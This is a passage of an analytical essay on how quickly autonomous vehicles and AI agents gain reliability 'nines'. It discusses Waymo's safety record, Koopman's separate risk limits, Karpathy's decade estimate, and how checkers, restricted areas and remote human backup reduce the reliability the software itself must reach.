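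Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that introducing the cars when they were 10 percent safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios over 15 years, and in all of them over the long term. In some cases, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. The two approaches resulted in about the same number of deaths only if the cars improved quickly without being widely used, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

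Cars 10 percent safer than human drivers would save few lives directly. If they did a tenth of American driving, they would prevent about 370 of the country's 36,640 annual road deaths. Savings in the hundreds of thousands have to come mostly from the cars spreading sooner and improving faster with the extra driving.

The half-million figure depends on wide use making the cars much safer, and Waymo's record gives only weak support for that. Its cars were much safer than human drivers almost from the start, so the company never had to decide whether to release a car that was only 10 percent better. Their lead has barely grown since, though the cars may have learned a great deal that their crash rate does not reflect, such as how to drive in new cities without getting worse.

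The argument for using these cars more widely does not depend on learning. If cars with 82 percent fewer injury crashes would replace ordinary driving on the same streets, every year of delay means more injuries. The remaining objection is that reducing the total number of injuries may not be enough to justify wider use.

### Why a lower average may not be enough

Koopman treats a lower average death rate as the starting point. In a deliberately extreme thought experiment, driverless cars replace every human driver and annual deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children on school crossings, killed by cars speeding through red lights. He does not think the public would accept this, even with 30,000 fewer deaths.

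In his other, less far-fetched example, robotaxis make passengers perfectly safe but triple pedestrian deaths from their 2022 level of 7,522. Total road deaths would still fall by more than 40 percent.

He calls a recognisable pattern of harm like this a risk hot spot, and wants cars to meet a separate limit for each important kind of risk. Cars should not endanger any group more than human drivers do, break traffic rules without good reason, or have known defects that would justify a recall. Doing well on one limit can't make up for failing another. Once a car meets all the limits, he sees no reason to wait for perfection, which puts him closer to RAND than his criticism suggests.

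In the time-per-nine model, each limit has its own number of missing nines and its own T, and the car is ready only when it meets every limit. Suppose a car needs one more nine on injury crashes, at two years per nine, and two more on stopped school buses, at four years per nine. It would be ready in two years if judged by its average, but in eight under Koopman's rule. If engineers repeatedly fail to fix a known fault, as with Waymo's cars and school buses, the model gives no date for when the car will be ready.

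The 2026 evidence supports each side on a different point. Waymo has had 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than its baseline, a larger reduction than for injury crashes overall, so it has not shifted risk onto them. But its risk is concentrated around stopped school buses and in closed freeway lanes, which led to recalls and a ban from California's freeways even while its average safety record was excellent.

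RAND's strongest reply to Koopman is that refusing the cars in his thought experiment would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year. Public anger alone is a weak reason to accept those deaths. But regulators rarely have to choose between allowing the cars everywhere and refusing them entirely. California took Waymo off the freeways and left it on city streets, which removed one concentrated risk and kept most of the benefit. Koopman's separate tests lead to few extra deaths when regulators can set a limit like this, but they could lead to many when the hazard could appear on any street.

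### Whether later nines come faster

Karpathy expects useful AI agents to take about a decade, and says his years at Tesla shaped that view. He told Patel that after 15 years of watching predictions in the field, "it just feels like a decade to me." At 20 to 30 months per nine, a decade would bring four to six more nines, but he did not derive his estimate by counting the nines still needed.

Patel raised one reason software might be harder than it looks. He roughly estimates that a human driver makes a mistake about once in seven years. A coding agent would produce seven years' worth of work much sooner, and a thousand copies running together would do it in under three days. Even if the copies failed as rarely as a careful person for the same amount of work, they could cause a serious failure twice a week.

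Some of Karpathy's remarks about driving are already out of date. In October 2025 he called driverless deployments "pretty minimal" and said that Waymo had very few cars because they were not economical. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company plans to grow from roughly 4,000 cars to 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. He may still be right that the cars are not economical. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, though the division also includes other businesses.

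Fleet growth is the main reason to expect later nines to come faster. Growing from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in about 14 months would be a tenfold increase every 20 months. If the fleet kept growing at that rate and the cars learned like the memorising learner, the time per nine would depend on the tail.

| Tail of rare situations | Data needed for one more nine | Time per nine at this growth rate |
|---|---|---|
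| Thin | 10 times | 20 months |
| Power law with a = 2 | 100 times | 40 months |
| Power law with a = 1.5 | 1,000 times | 5 years |

Fleet growth can therefore keep T steady, but only while it continues. A hundredfold increase from 20,000 cars would mean two million. Waymo's total distance nearly tripled in the year to June 2026. If the thin-tailed row applied, its airbag crash rate should have fallen by about two thirds, but it fell by only about a quarter. Other drivers' mistakes cause some of the remaining crashes, so the rate of crashes caused by Waymo's own cars may have fallen by more than that.

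Patel argued to Karpathy that driverless-car companies had spent years teaching their systems to recognise objects and apply some common sense to unfamiliar scenes, and that general-purpose models now come with both abilities. Putting AI into a new line of work might therefore be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy replied that he was not sure how much of that earlier work the models make unnecessary, because language models still have many gaps. He readily agreed that software spreads far more easily than anything physical.

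Expanding to new cities has become easier. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a single week. This lets the cars drive in more places, but it adds no nines of reliability in the places they already served. The problems with school buses and closed lanes count against the idea that common sense now comes automatically, since a person needs very little of it to handle either.

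Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other games by playing against itself. Both improve in a loop, in which better performance produces better data, which improves performance further. This process took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for driverless cars, because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last.

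Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing its predictions partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. The checks that catch such errors take time, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow adoption will remain normal for high-stakes tasks.

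Waymo's rides tripled in a year, but it drives only one in every 19,000 miles driven in America. If its mileage tripled every year, it would take about seven years to reach a tenth of American driving, and if it doubled every year, about eleven. AI's independent role is also limited in Utah's prescription trial, where physicians were still checking every one of Doctronic's renewals after seven months. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up for the amount of dangerous work that AI does alone, but less well for the rate of growth.

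No record yet shows later nines coming faster than earlier ones. The time per nine, T, is probably not constant, because it depends on how quickly exposure grows and how many failures share a cause, both of which can change. For driving, a range of two to eight years per nine fits the evidence better than any single figure. For agents, even that range would be a guess, because most of their measured progress is below 90% reliability, the first nine.

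### Ways to need fewer nines

A check that takes little effort can replace years of improvement in the system. Suppose a system fails on a share p of attempts, a checker passes a share m of the bad results and all the good ones, and the system tries again until a result passes. If the attempts are independent, the share of accepted results that are bad is pm/(1 − p + pm).

| Success on one attempt | Share of bad results the checker misses | Accepted results that are bad |
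|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 900 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |

If a system succeeds 90 percent of the time, a checker that catches 99 percent of its bad results adds almost two nines to the reliability of the results it accepts. If each nine takes three years to achieve, the customer can start using the system nearly six years sooner. A system that seldom succeeds needs a much better checker to reach the same reliability, because the bad results that the checker misses make up a larger share of those it accepts.

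A computer can verify each step of a mathematical proof, so a program that searches for proofs could fail 99 times in 100 and still be valuable. A driverless car can't retry a junction after a collision. Karpathy made the same distinction within software, between casual projects and programs that many people depend on.

A later screening can also catch what an earlier one missed. The eye-screening system IDx-DR, with a sensitivity of 87 percent (less than one nine), won approval two years before Waymo opened its service to the public. Its patients usually come back after a year. If the system's misses were independent, two yearly screenings would catch about 98 percent of cases. The true figure is probably lower, because an eye that is hard to read one year may be hard to read the next.

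Limiting where a system works can save even more time. If a tenth of a city's miles produce 90 percent of a car's failures, avoiding them cuts its failure rate per mile ninefold, or almost a full nine. But people also crash less on easy roads, so part of this gain disappears when the car is compared with human drivers on the same roads. If the human crash rate on the remaining roads is a fifth of the citywide rate, the car needs 0.7 of a nine more reliability to match it. The restriction therefore helps most when it excludes places that are hard for the machine but easy for people, such as a freeway with one lane closed.

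Human backup lets a service meet the same reliability requirement with less reliable software. A remote worker who prevents nine in ten of the software's remaining failures adds one nine to the service's reliability. Karpathy told Patel that robotaxi companies have moved the person out of the passenger's sight rather than really removing them, though he admitted he did not know the details of Waymo's system.

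Suppose a ride service needs six nines of reliability and its software has one at the first demonstration. If each additional nine takes three years, the service can open 15 years after the demonstration. If avoiding difficult streets adds one nine and remote staff add another, it can open after nine years. To drive on every street without remote staff, the software must still gain those two nines itself, which takes six more years.
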